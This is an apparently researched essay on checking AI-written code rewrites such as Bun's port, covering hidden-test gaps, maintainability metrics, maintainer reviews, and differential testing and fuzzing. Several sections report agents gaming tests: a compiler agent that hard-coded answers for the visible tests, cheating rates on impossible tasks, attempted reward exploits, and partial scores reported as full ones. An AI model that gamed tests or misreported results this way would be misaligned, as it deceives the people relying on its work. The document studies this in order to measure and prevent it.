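In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function with its defaults raised an error. The generated test passed only if the function raised that error. Anyone who later corrected the function would see the test fail and might conclude that the correction was wrong.

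Even the second row is better than normal practice. Those tests failed on the code the model was looking at, and existing tools would have discarded or rewritten them because a generated test is usually kept only if it passes. Under that rule, none of the kept tests could have revealed the planted fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the harmful tests through later changes to the same projects, and 83 to 91 per cent still enforced faulty behaviour at the end. In a deliberately harsh simulation that combined many faults in one codebase, the projects' own tests detected only 14 to 30 per cent of the faults.

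These rates apply to faults that had already escaped the existing tests, and to a small model that the researchers told to make its test pass. A stronger model working from written requirements might do much better. In a rewrite, unlike in ordinary development, the team can also check each new test by running it on the old program before accepting it. A test that passes on the port and fails on the old program points to a regression or a deliberate change, and somebody can find out which. This check would still miss faults that both programs share.

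### What hidden tests reveal

Wu and colleagues review an experiment on 449 bug-fixing tasks that shows a drawback of repeated repair. Models fixed bugs with the help of generated tests, and the experimenters then judged the fixes with tests they had withheld.

| | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first fixes | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after more repair | 251 | 64 (25%) |
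| GPT-4o, first fixes | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, after more repair | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Further repair gave each model 22 more passing fixes. Claude's net gain was 8 fixes that also passed the withheld tests and 14 that did not, and GPT-4o's was 9 and 13. Repair was therefore worth doing, but a pass after repair was much less reliable than a pass on the first fix. Both models are old, so the proportions may not hold for current ones.

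Larger programs give agents more room to overfit. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. The agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, passed nearly all the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues then measured the gap

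Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, an agent building a C compiler wrote a program that compiled nothing and instead looked up the correct output for each visible test in a 2,900-line table. The program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

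Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. An honest programmer of limited skill would also leave a gap between visible and hidden scores, because combining features is harder than handling each alone. Zhao and colleagues are therefore too broad in calling the whole gap "reward hacking", their term for scoring well without doing the intended job.

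Adding some of the harder combinations to the visible tests narrowed the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler from Anthropic that Regehr criticised. Its developers had used GCC's torture suite throughout, but the compiler passed only 83.3 per cent of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite checks only that valid programs work, so agents could pass it without writing code to reject invalid ones.

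Even that score probably overstates the compiler's performance, because 150 of the 299 tests came from the torture suite and were not held out for this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two thirds of the other 149.

Unlike the agents in SpecBench, Bun's agents could read the old source, and they had 60,000 tests instead of an average of 59. The gaps in SpecBench therefore don't predict how many faults Bun's port contains. The port is more like the C compiler, whose agents passed a large suite but missed a category of behaviour that the suite didn't test.

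Held-out tests can be weak. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, withholds its official tests, so agents can't fit their patches to them directly. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened these tests, first by adding tests for code that the patches affect but the old tests never ran, then by creating wrong patches that still passed and writing tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20 per cent.

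Some of those rejections may be unfair. Before the main evaluation, the researchers found 53 tasks in which a new test required details specific to the official solution, and they revised or removed those tests. In a separate audit of 877 passing patches, 260 behaved differently from the official solution on generated inputs. Reviewers inspected 77 of these, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51.

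### How often agents exploit tests

Researchers also measure how often agents pass tests by methods the agents have reason to know are illegitimate. The rates vary widely because some tasks offer more opportunities to cheat than others.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) changed coding tasks so that no genuine solution could pass. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for a similar test. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of the impossible problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The rates for Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 per cent. The instruction reduced cheating, but not enough to rely on. These rates describe models that cannot succeed honestly, which is rarely the case in a port with working source code to copy.

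On ordinary tasks the rates are usually lower, but they rose with some recent releases. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts only confirmed violations. It gives these rates for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal:

| Earlier model | Rate | Later model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.49% | Claude Opus 5 | 4.48% |
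| Claude Fable 5 | 1.49% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.28% | GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.82% |

The Claude figures match one, two or three violations in 67 cases, so those increases could easily be chance. In another comparison, with 104 cases, the rate rose from 1.92 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68.27 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol. Only some agents could reach the internet or a project's later history, so part of that rise may reflect differences in access rather than in the models.

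*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) ran eight models three times each on 20 coding tasks and saw suspicious behaviour on 18 of them, more often on the harder ones. It concludes from a separate test of Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models have overcome the problems early users reported. The higher rate for Opus 5 is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 used the widest range of tricks on machine-learning tasks, including reporting a score on part of a test as the score on the whole. No agent cheated on the benchmark's mathematics task, which offered no easy way to do so.

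*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an ambiguous case in which an agent patching Carbon, a PHP date library, added a condition because of a configuration it had seen in the visible tests. The code might also be correct for other configurations, but only tests that use them would show whether it is.

Good protection can keep agents from gaining by cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) set agents very long tasks, including a rewrite of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in Rust. Auditors found at least one attempted exploit on 15 of 20 tasks, but none earned a reward. The attempts used 5 to 45 per cent as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so agents under pressure to save tokens have a reason to try.

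### Keeping part of the suite independent

Bun met the first condition for independence because people wrote most of its tests before the port began, for purposes other than testing the port. This protects the expected values in those tests from mistakes in the port. Tests written during a port can also be independent if whoever writes them works from a specification or the old program and doesn't look at the new code.

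Agents should also be unable to edit the tests they have to pass. A team can keep the official copy where agents have no write access, and require a person to approve each change and record the reason. The smaller stack frames would have been a good enough reason to approve the new TOML test. The rule would also have left a public list of every changed expectation, so outsiders would not have had to work out what changed from commit messages.

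The remaining protection is to withhold some tests until the end, which Sumner does not describe doing. Bun could have removed a random tenth of its 4,174 Linux test files, about 417, before the agents started. If all 417 had passed on their first run, the rule of three would have put the failure rate for similar test files below about 0.7 per cent. If some had failed, the share of failures would have shown how far the visible results overstated the port's quality. Agents could then have fixed those failures, but the team would have needed a new set of withheld tests for another fair measurement.

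A randomly withheld tenth of the tests will miss the same kinds of bugs as the rest of the suite. For example, withholding part of the torture suite would not have revealed that Anthropic's compiler accepts invalid programs. Bun's tests are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. Some of the withheld tests should therefore be new and cover malformed inputs and combinations of features that the old suite doesn't cover.

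## What behavioural tests cannot see: architecture, maintainability and performance

Better tests would catch more of a port's wrong outputs, but they would not show how the new program is organised. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ are two candidate rewrites of the same program. If

Q₁(t) = Q₂(t) for every t in T,

then a suite that compares outputs passes both or fails both, however different their code is. Adding tests does not help. If the two programs agree on every permitted input, even a proof that they match the old program gives them the same verdict. To judge structure, somebody has to examine the code itself, either by reading it or with a tool that calculates something from its text.

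### Putting a number on structure

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, calculate how much of a program's complexity has piled up in its most complicated functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. It is roughly one plus the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops. They then combine it with the function's length to get a mass:

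mass(f) = complexity(f) × √lines(f).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a billing program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and five smaller functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each smaller one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. The total mass is 300, so erosion is 200/300, or about 67 per cent.

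A programmer now splits the large function into five functions of about 20 lines, each with a complexity of about 5. No function is above the threshold any more, so erosion falls to zero. The program still prints the same invoices, and nobody has to change a test.

The formula is only a rough guide to quality. A programmer could split the large function at arbitrary points, which would also bring erosion to zero but make the code harder to follow. Thirty short copies of the leap-year rule would score zero too. Orlanski and colleagues look for copies with a second measure, verbosity, which is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Neither measure assesses whether each part of the program has a sensible purpose.

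### What happens when agents extend their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. Within a problem, each checkpoint requires something new from the same program. One problem is a code search tool that begins with text searches in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

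The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session, with only the new specification and the code from the previous checkpoint. It never gets the tests. Orlanski and colleagues tried 15 models, and none solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every old and new test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose sevenfold. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, in which each of seven options had a nearly identical pair of branches.

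For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects and sampled 13,667 commits from their histories.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are hard to compare because the agents' programs were new and small, so one added feature could change the proportions far more than a commit to a large library would. The difference in average levels is better evidence. Average erosion was between 0.32 and 0.37 in every group of human projects, from hobby projects to the most popular frameworks.

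Telling agents to write better code helped at the start. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan before any code. The list cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But in most runs the code still got worse at about the same rate as without the prompts. The prompts also raised the cost of each checkpoint by 12 per cent on average.

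Models from the second half of 2026 have improved on some of these measures. The figures in the table come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, with GPT-5.5 included for comparison. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
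| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

The best score has risen by only three checkpoints, from 29 to 32. At extra high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code is less redundant than the average human project's, but its complexity is still more concentrated. More effort lowered erosion for both Astra and Opus 5.5, but cost three to four times as much. These comparisons are approximate because the leaderboard includes unlabelled runs with the quality prompts, and its list of wasteful patterns is longer than the paper's.

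### Flaws in programs that work

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of flaws in larger programs. They built ten mobile, web and utility applications with Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, and supervised it one feature at a time. The applications averaged 16,965 lines of code in 114 files. The researchers checked the features by hand, and the applications scored an average of 91 per cent for functional correctness.

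They then ran two tools that search code for design problems. CodeScene reported 1,305 issues and SonarQube 3,193. Duplicated code, overlong methods and tangled logic were among the most common. Many of the issues were violations of the principle that each part of a program should have one responsibility.

These totals are weak evidence of how bad the designs were. The two tools agreed on only 133 issues, so the count depends heavily on which tool a team uses. The researchers also discarded 1,612 of SonarQube's warnings as false alarms, and some of the remaining issues concern accessibility for disabled users rather than architecture. Without similar applications written by people for comparison, these figures can't show whether Cursor's designs were worse than usual.

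A close reading of a few hundred lines can be more informative. When Doernenburg had agents add support for the code-hosting service GitLab to his Mac application, one proposed a cache the application didn't need and couldn't explain why it had proposed it. An agent also wrote complicated logic to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. Code that duplicated the logic for building web addresses often left out a feature of the original, such as a setting that lets developers point the application at a test server. So the duplication had already caused a difference in behaviour, though not one an ordinary user would notice.

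### Patches that pass but that maintainers would refuse

A project's maintainers read code before they accept it, so their decisions give another measure of quality. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

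The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, without being told which patches were human and which were AI. They accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

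Maintainers could refuse a passing patch for poor quality, for breaking other code or for failing to fix the problem. METR charts these reasons for each model but gives no percentages. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. Fewer than half of the passing patches must therefore have been refused for quality alone, and better tests could have caught some of the other refused patches.

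Many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches failed the tests, whereas Claude 4 Opus more often produced patches whose only fault was poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul objects that good and bad style come down to the maintainer's taste. METR's adjustment allows for some of the differences between maintainers' opinions. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it at least 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

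The more serious limitation for judging architecture is that the changes were small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room to damage a program's structure. The agents also had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the quality complaints.

Newer models have a similar gap on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI that includes open-ended features. Its basic score counts tasks that an agent solved, and its "tasteful" score also takes account of design preferences and a judge's view of the code. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results:

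| Model | Basic score | Tasteful score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic score and last on the tasteful score, so a team that chose a model by behaviour alone would pick the one whose solutions this judge rated lowest.

### Changes that do harm only in combination

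In real projects, agents' changes often look no worse than people's. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared changes meant to make programs faster and found that average complexity rose in 40 per cent of the agents' changes and 42 per cent of the human ones, although the agents' largest increases were bigger. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5 per cent of the agents' attempts to tidy up code, including many that removed old warnings from a code-checking tool but introduced new ones.

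But a program's architecture can deteriorate even if every change looks reasonable. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, describes such a case in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*. In early 2026, as his company, 37signals, was finishing version 5 of its project management tool Basecamp, it let designers build features themselves with agents. He says the changes "individually perhaps could have been justified", but together they "destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers had to repair it by hand.

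Heinemeier Hansson gives one reason in 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, a podcast from July 2026. A human programmer who gets an awkward request will often suggest a simpler version that does 90 per cent of the job for 10 per cent of the complexity. An agent, he says, does what the designer asked, even if that takes 700 lines where 35 would do. The company adopted a rule that designers could build whatever they liked on a separate branch, but a senior programmer had to review any Ruby or JavaScript before it was merged. Sometimes the programmer kept the design and threw away all the code.

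This is a recollection from one company, without measurements. In the Fridman interview, Heinemeier Hansson says that things are "quite different now" and that agents wrote all the code for the latest version of his Linux system, Omarchy, though he still reviewed the shape of all of it. He says that Basecamp, an older and larger codebase, has been surprisingly hard to hand over to agents. He also thinks that many successful companies have awful code that people wrote without AI.

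A small experiment shows the same process with tests as the only check. In *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture*, fffej ran OpenAI's Codex in a loop on a library that retries failed operations. In each round, the agent chose a feature, wrote it and tested it. A script merged the feature if the tests passed and discarded it otherwise.

After 19 features, every test passed and the tests covered 80 per cent of the lines. But the agent had attached every feature to a single class, which now took 13 parameters to set up. At least one test called the code without checking the result, so it passed as long as nothing crashed.

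The functions in this library averaged just under three lines, so its erosion score would probably be excellent. But one class did everything, and a formula based on function size doesn't measure that. fffej thinks a human reviewer would have split the class after three or four features. The agent never did, because each round began with the question of what to add next. The setup was deliberately extreme, and prompting the agent to reorganise the code regularly might have prevented some of the damage.

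### Inherited and invented structure

In all these cases, agents designed at least part of the code. Bun's agents mostly copied a design that people had made. Sumner shows one function in both languages, and the Rust version keeps the order of the checks and even the comments. He planned to start restructuring the code only after version 1.4 shipped.

A faithful port also keeps decisions whose reasons no longer apply. Bun's developers had split some very large Zig functions because the compiled code used too much stack space. Rust's compiler reuses that space, so the splits are no longer necessary, but a file-by-file translation preserves them. File-by-file translation also preserved the off-by-one error in the list of file names.

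Bun's unsafe blocks also come largely from the old design. Zig code anywhere in the program could misuse memory, and no keyword marked the risky lines. Rust requires such code to be marked with `unsafe`, so people can now count the blocks. Bun's audit estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of the 13,365 unsafe blocks and that about 4,000 would have to stay. Two thirds of the total came from the Zig port, performance needs and calls to C or C++. AI agents produced these estimates, and they classified individual blocks only for the four most common patterns.

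Seven weeks later, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`. He reports that 78 per cent of the blocks are a single line, typically one call into a C library or one pointer from C++. Such blocks are easier to check than long ones. The test suite can help the team detect whether replacing a block has broken something, but its results don't show how many blocks remain.

The port changed the architecture in an important way by splitting the code into crates, which lets the compiler reject circular dependencies like those in the Zig code.

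Agents that build a program against a test suite have no older design to copy. Those that wrote Anthropic's C compiler of February 2026 had to decide how to divide the work among the parts of the program. Textbooks describe the usual stages of a compiler, which makes this easier than designing something new. GCC's tests could only check what the compiler did with each program. The faults that Regehr and Zhao found were also faults in behaviour, so they don't show how hard it would be to add a missing feature.

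A team that ports code mechanically already knows the strengths and weaknesses of the old architecture, and most of them will still apply. If the team rebuilds the system instead, it can't learn anything about the new architecture from a passing suite.

### Correct answers that arrive too late

Performance can suffer in the same way. One LLM-written reimplementation of the database SQLite was reportedly thousands of times slower than the original, a difference that a single design decision can cause.

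Suppose a table holds a million customers. A database that keeps them in a balanced search tree can find one in about 20 comparisons, because 2^20 is about a million. A database that reads the table from the beginning needs 500,000 comparisons on average, 25,000 times as many. On a test table with eight customers, the two databases need about 3 and 4.5 comparisons. Both return the right customer, so both pass a test suite that has no time limits.

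Unlike architecture, speed is observable from outside, so a test can check it. Fixed time limits work badly, though. A strict limit fails whenever the test machine is busy, and a loose one misses most slowdowns. In a rewrite, the team can instead time both programs on inputs of increasing size n and calculate

R(n) = time of the new program / time of the old program.

If R stays near 1.2, the new program is about 20 per cent slower at every size, which may be acceptable. If R keeps growing with n, the new program probably uses a worse method, and a large enough input will make it unusable.

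A mechanical port is less likely to have this problem because it copies the old program's methods along with its structure. That helps explain why Bun's speed changed by only a few per cent. The risk returns when agents change the code, even if they are trying to make it faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Nine of them either did not significantly speed up the main workload or slowed it down. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover.

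Most of the tests that came with these fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could show that the program still gave the right answers but not that it had become faster.

### If agents do the maintenance

All of this may matter less if agents, rather than people, will maintain the code. An agent can read a tangled function in seconds and doesn't get bored updating thirty copies of a rule. Agents also make code easy to replace. Heinemeier Hansson says that programmers feel little attachment to code that came from a prompt, so they can throw it away and start again. A team might also leave messy code for a year and let a better model clean it up. On this view, measures such as erosion mainly reflect the limits of human readers.

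SlopCodeBench provides some evidence against this. As the agents' code eroded, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold, and the pass rate on the core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent. The pass rate on the hidden tests of detailed functionality fell much less, from 62.7 to 57.7 per cent. But later checkpoints also involve a larger program, so costs might have risen even if the code had stayed tidy.

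The prompt experiments are a better test because they varied code quality on the same problems. If good structure helped agents, the tidier code should have passed more often.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Checkpoints fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| | List of bad habits | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| | List of bad habits | 0.28 | 9.2% |
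| | Plan first | 0.39 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| | List of bad habits | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 8.2% |

Neither prompt raised the pass rate for any of the three models, and the rate fell in five of the six cases. The leaderboard's newer runs don't show an obvious benefit from good structure either. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 runs, 0.79, but also the second-highest share of checkpoints fully passed, 15.3 per cent.

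This supports the objection, but only over a short period. The problems have three to eight checkpoints, while a real codebase goes through thousands of changes, and technical debt is supposed to cause more problems over time. The prompts may also have distracted the agents from getting the details right, which would hide any benefit from the tidier code.

Programmers who work with agents report that poor structure slows the agents down. Doernenburg wrote in January 2026 that agents, like people, have more trouble with a complicated codebase. In July, Heinemeier Hansson described a loop at 37signals in which a designer asked for a feature and the agent broke two other things, then broke three more while fixing one of them. Neither account includes measurements, and newer models may cope better.

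A more direct experiment would have agents make the same fifty changes to two versions of a program that have the same outputs but different structures. The researchers would then compare the costs and the number of regressions. If the badly structured version cost twice as much to change, a team could weigh that against the price of a redesign. If the results were the same for both versions, the team would have much less reason to pay for tidying code that only agents will edit.

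## Stronger checks on behaviour: comparison, fuzzing and proof

A team can run the old program and the rewrite on millions of inputs that the old test suite never included, then compare the results. Other checks look for crashes or memory misuse, so they don't need expected results. A proof can cover every possible input.

### Running the old and new programs side by side

Differential testing has four steps:

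1. Generate inputs.
2. Run both programs on each input.
3. Compare everything the programs produce, including return values, printed text, exit codes and files.
4. Discard inputs on which the old program's behaviour is undefined, and trace each remaining difference to its cause.

The inputs can be simple. Hassnain used fixed scripts to generate nearly all the inputs when retesting eleven C-to-Rust translators. For whole-number arguments, the scripts used the ends of the permitted range, powers of two and their neighbours, and some values in between. For command-line utilities, they tried options singly and in pairs on a set of files, including an empty file, a large file and a binary file.

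One of the C functions packs four bytes into a 32-bit number. It shifts the second byte 8 places to the left, the third 16 and the fourth 24. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the result is

24 + 211 × 2^8 + 56 × 2^16 + 46 × 2^24 = 775,475,992.

The Rust translation shifted each byte before widening it to 32 bits. The shift operation it used resets the shift distance to zero at every multiple of eight, so shifting a byte by 8, 16 or 24 left it unchanged. The translation therefore added the four bytes and returned 337. Both versions return 5 for the bytes 5, 0, 0 and 0, so a test with those values would pass, but almost any random input reveals the fault.

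Comparing only part of the output can hide obvious faults. The translator RustMap produced a version of the compression program bzip2 that put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, and the ordinary decompressor rejects such files. RustMap's check passed this version because it first ran each file through a tool for recovering damaged data.

The fourth step prevents false alarms. When Hassnain fuzzed 36 faulty translations from VERT for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported 24 failures, but only 6 were real differences on inputs for which the C code's behaviour was defined. In C, for example, adding one to the largest integer is undefined, so the Rust version can't be wrong there. But users may have relied for years on whatever the compiled program did with these inputs, so discarding them may be unfair to those users.

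The programs' outputs can also differ for harmless reasons, such as reading the clock or choosing random numbers. The team can give both programs the same clock and random seed. It can also ignore the affected parts of the output, but then it will miss any faults there.

Differential testing takes little effort if the old program still runs, but it can't find a fault on an input the generator never produces. The paper on Syzygy, another translator, reports testing a compressor on a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. That range excludes the empty input, for which the original writes a final block of data and the translation writes nothing.

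Generating inputs for Bun would be harder because most of its inputs are programs. But the crash on truncated UTF-16 text would have been easy to find. If someone had given both versions random files that began with the UTF-16 marker, about half the files would have had an odd number of bytes and crashed the port.

### When the old program is wrong

Suppose the old calendar function returns 29 days for February 1900, and the team wants the rewrite to correct this. Differential testing will report the correction as a fault. The simplest solution is to port the mistake and fix it in a separate change after the comparison is finished. Every difference found during the comparison is then a porting error.

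If the fix can't wait, the team can define a set B of inputs on which the behaviour should change. With P as the old program, Q as the new one and S(x) as the result users should get, the check becomes

Q(x) = P(x) for every tested x outside B, and Q(x) = S(x) for every tested x in B.

Here B would contain February in every century year not divisible by 400. The definition has to be this narrow because a broader one, such as "all dates before 1950", would also hide real regressions. The team still has to work out S itself for the inputs in B.

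Hassnain always treated the C code as right, and so counted one correct translation as faulty when the C was wrong. In the benchmark for another translator, AdaTrans, the C programs for 7 of 100 problems did not give the benchmark's own expected answers, so no translation of those seven could match both the C program and the expected answers.

Ahmed and Galib take expected results from their extracted list of business rules rather than from the old code. In their experiments, the list captured 92.3 per cent of the rules in an expert's reference version, and 90.2 per cent of its entries were right. If a rewrite drops one of the missing rules, tests based on the list won't detect the omission, but a comparison with the old program might. The list is more useful than a comparison for finding rules that the old program gets wrong.

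### Checking one method at a time

Comparing whole programs works poorly while a port is unfinished, because one faulty function can make every test that reaches it fail. *MOCKINGBIRD* (Ke, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check each piece separately when translating Java projects into Python.

Their system runs the Java tests and records every method call, including its inputs, result and any changes to stored data. It then calls the translated method with the same inputs. Whenever that method calls another part of the program, a stand-in called a mock returns the answer recorded from the Java version. The system compares the translated method's result and changes to stored data with the recorded ones.

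The researchers tried this on ten projects with 4,643 methods and compared it with AlphaTrans, an earlier system that runs each translated method inside the Java program.

| | Mocks | AlphaTrans |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 43.1% | 24.5% |
| Failed | 26.9% | 16.2% |
| Could not be checked | 30.0% | 59.3% |

When the researchers translated the projects' tests into Python instead, only 7 per cent of the methods passed all the relevant tests. The mocks' advantage came partly from extra, automatically generated tests. Without these, only 29.7 per cent of the methods passed.

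Three people also judged 700 of the translated methods without seeing the verdicts. The mocks had accepted no wrong translations and rejected six correct ones, while AlphaTrans had accepted 17 wrong ones and rejected 53 correct ones. The mocks caught a change in one translation that AlphaTrans had accepted, where the Java code only checked whether a list had another item but the Python code removed the item.

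The researchers used small, older models, so the pass rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method also can't show whether the translated pieces work together, because each one receives recorded outputs instead of real ones from the other pieces. The database program in SpecBench that handled joins and grouping separately, but not together, could have passed a check like this.

### Properties and fuzzing

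Property-based testing can check a rewrite without the old program. A developer states something that should be true for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that makes it false. When the tool finds one, it usually tries to simplify that input so the cause is easier to see.

For example, any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years, so they have 146,097 days. A calendar function that treats every fourth year as a leap year gives 146,100. A test that checks the total exposes this mistake, and nobody needs to know the right answer for a particular year. But a function that wrongly makes 1900 a leap year and 2000 an ordinary one, and repeats this every 400 years, still gives 146,097. The test catches only faults that break the stated property, and choosing good properties takes skill.

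Fuzzing needs even less, because a crash is almost always a fault. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random, and records which parts of the program each new input reaches. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

This feedback greatly reduces the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a parser accepts only files that start with four particular bytes. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average. If the parser checks the bytes in turn, each correct guess reaches new code, so a fuzzer that changes one byte at a time needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total.

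After the merge, Bun's team set up continuous fuzzing of this kind for its parsers, which read 14 kinds of input, from JavaScript and CSS to settings files. When the fuzzer finds a bug, Claude reproduces it and proposes a fix, which a person reviews. Sumner reports that the parsers had run 100 billion times by July, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. This process finds bugs with little human effort, but it doesn't give a failure rate for users, whose inputs rarely resemble a fuzzer's. The count also doesn't separate faults that the port introduced from those it inherited.

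A fuzzer alone would probably have found only one of the four regressions that Sumner describes in detail, the crash on an odd number of bytes. The misprinted package name didn't crash anything. The limit on long file names took more than 270,000 names to reach, and fuzzers usually keep their inputs small.

Fuzzing misses many bugs, even crashes and security faults. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Bun also uses, writes JavaScript programs, and BigSleep uses a language model to look for bugs. In six months Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 45, with an overlap of only 25 per cent. Further experiments suggested that the true overlap was nearer 60 per cent, but each tool could still find many bugs that the other could not.

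Wrong results are harder still to catch, because a fuzzer can't distinguish them from correct ones. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that bugs that break an unstated rule about how software should work rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Developers doing a rewrite can find many of these bugs more easily by giving each of the fuzzer's inputs to both the old and new programs and comparing the results.

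### Tools that watch memory

AddressSanitizer detects hidden memory faults. It has the compiler add a check before each read or write, puts forbidden zones around each block of memory, and delays reusing freed blocks. If the program touches a forbidden zone or a freed block, it stops with a report instead of continuing with bad data. The checks typically slow a program to about half its normal speed, which is acceptable in testing. A companion tool, LeakSanitizer, checks for memory that the program never freed and can no longer reach.

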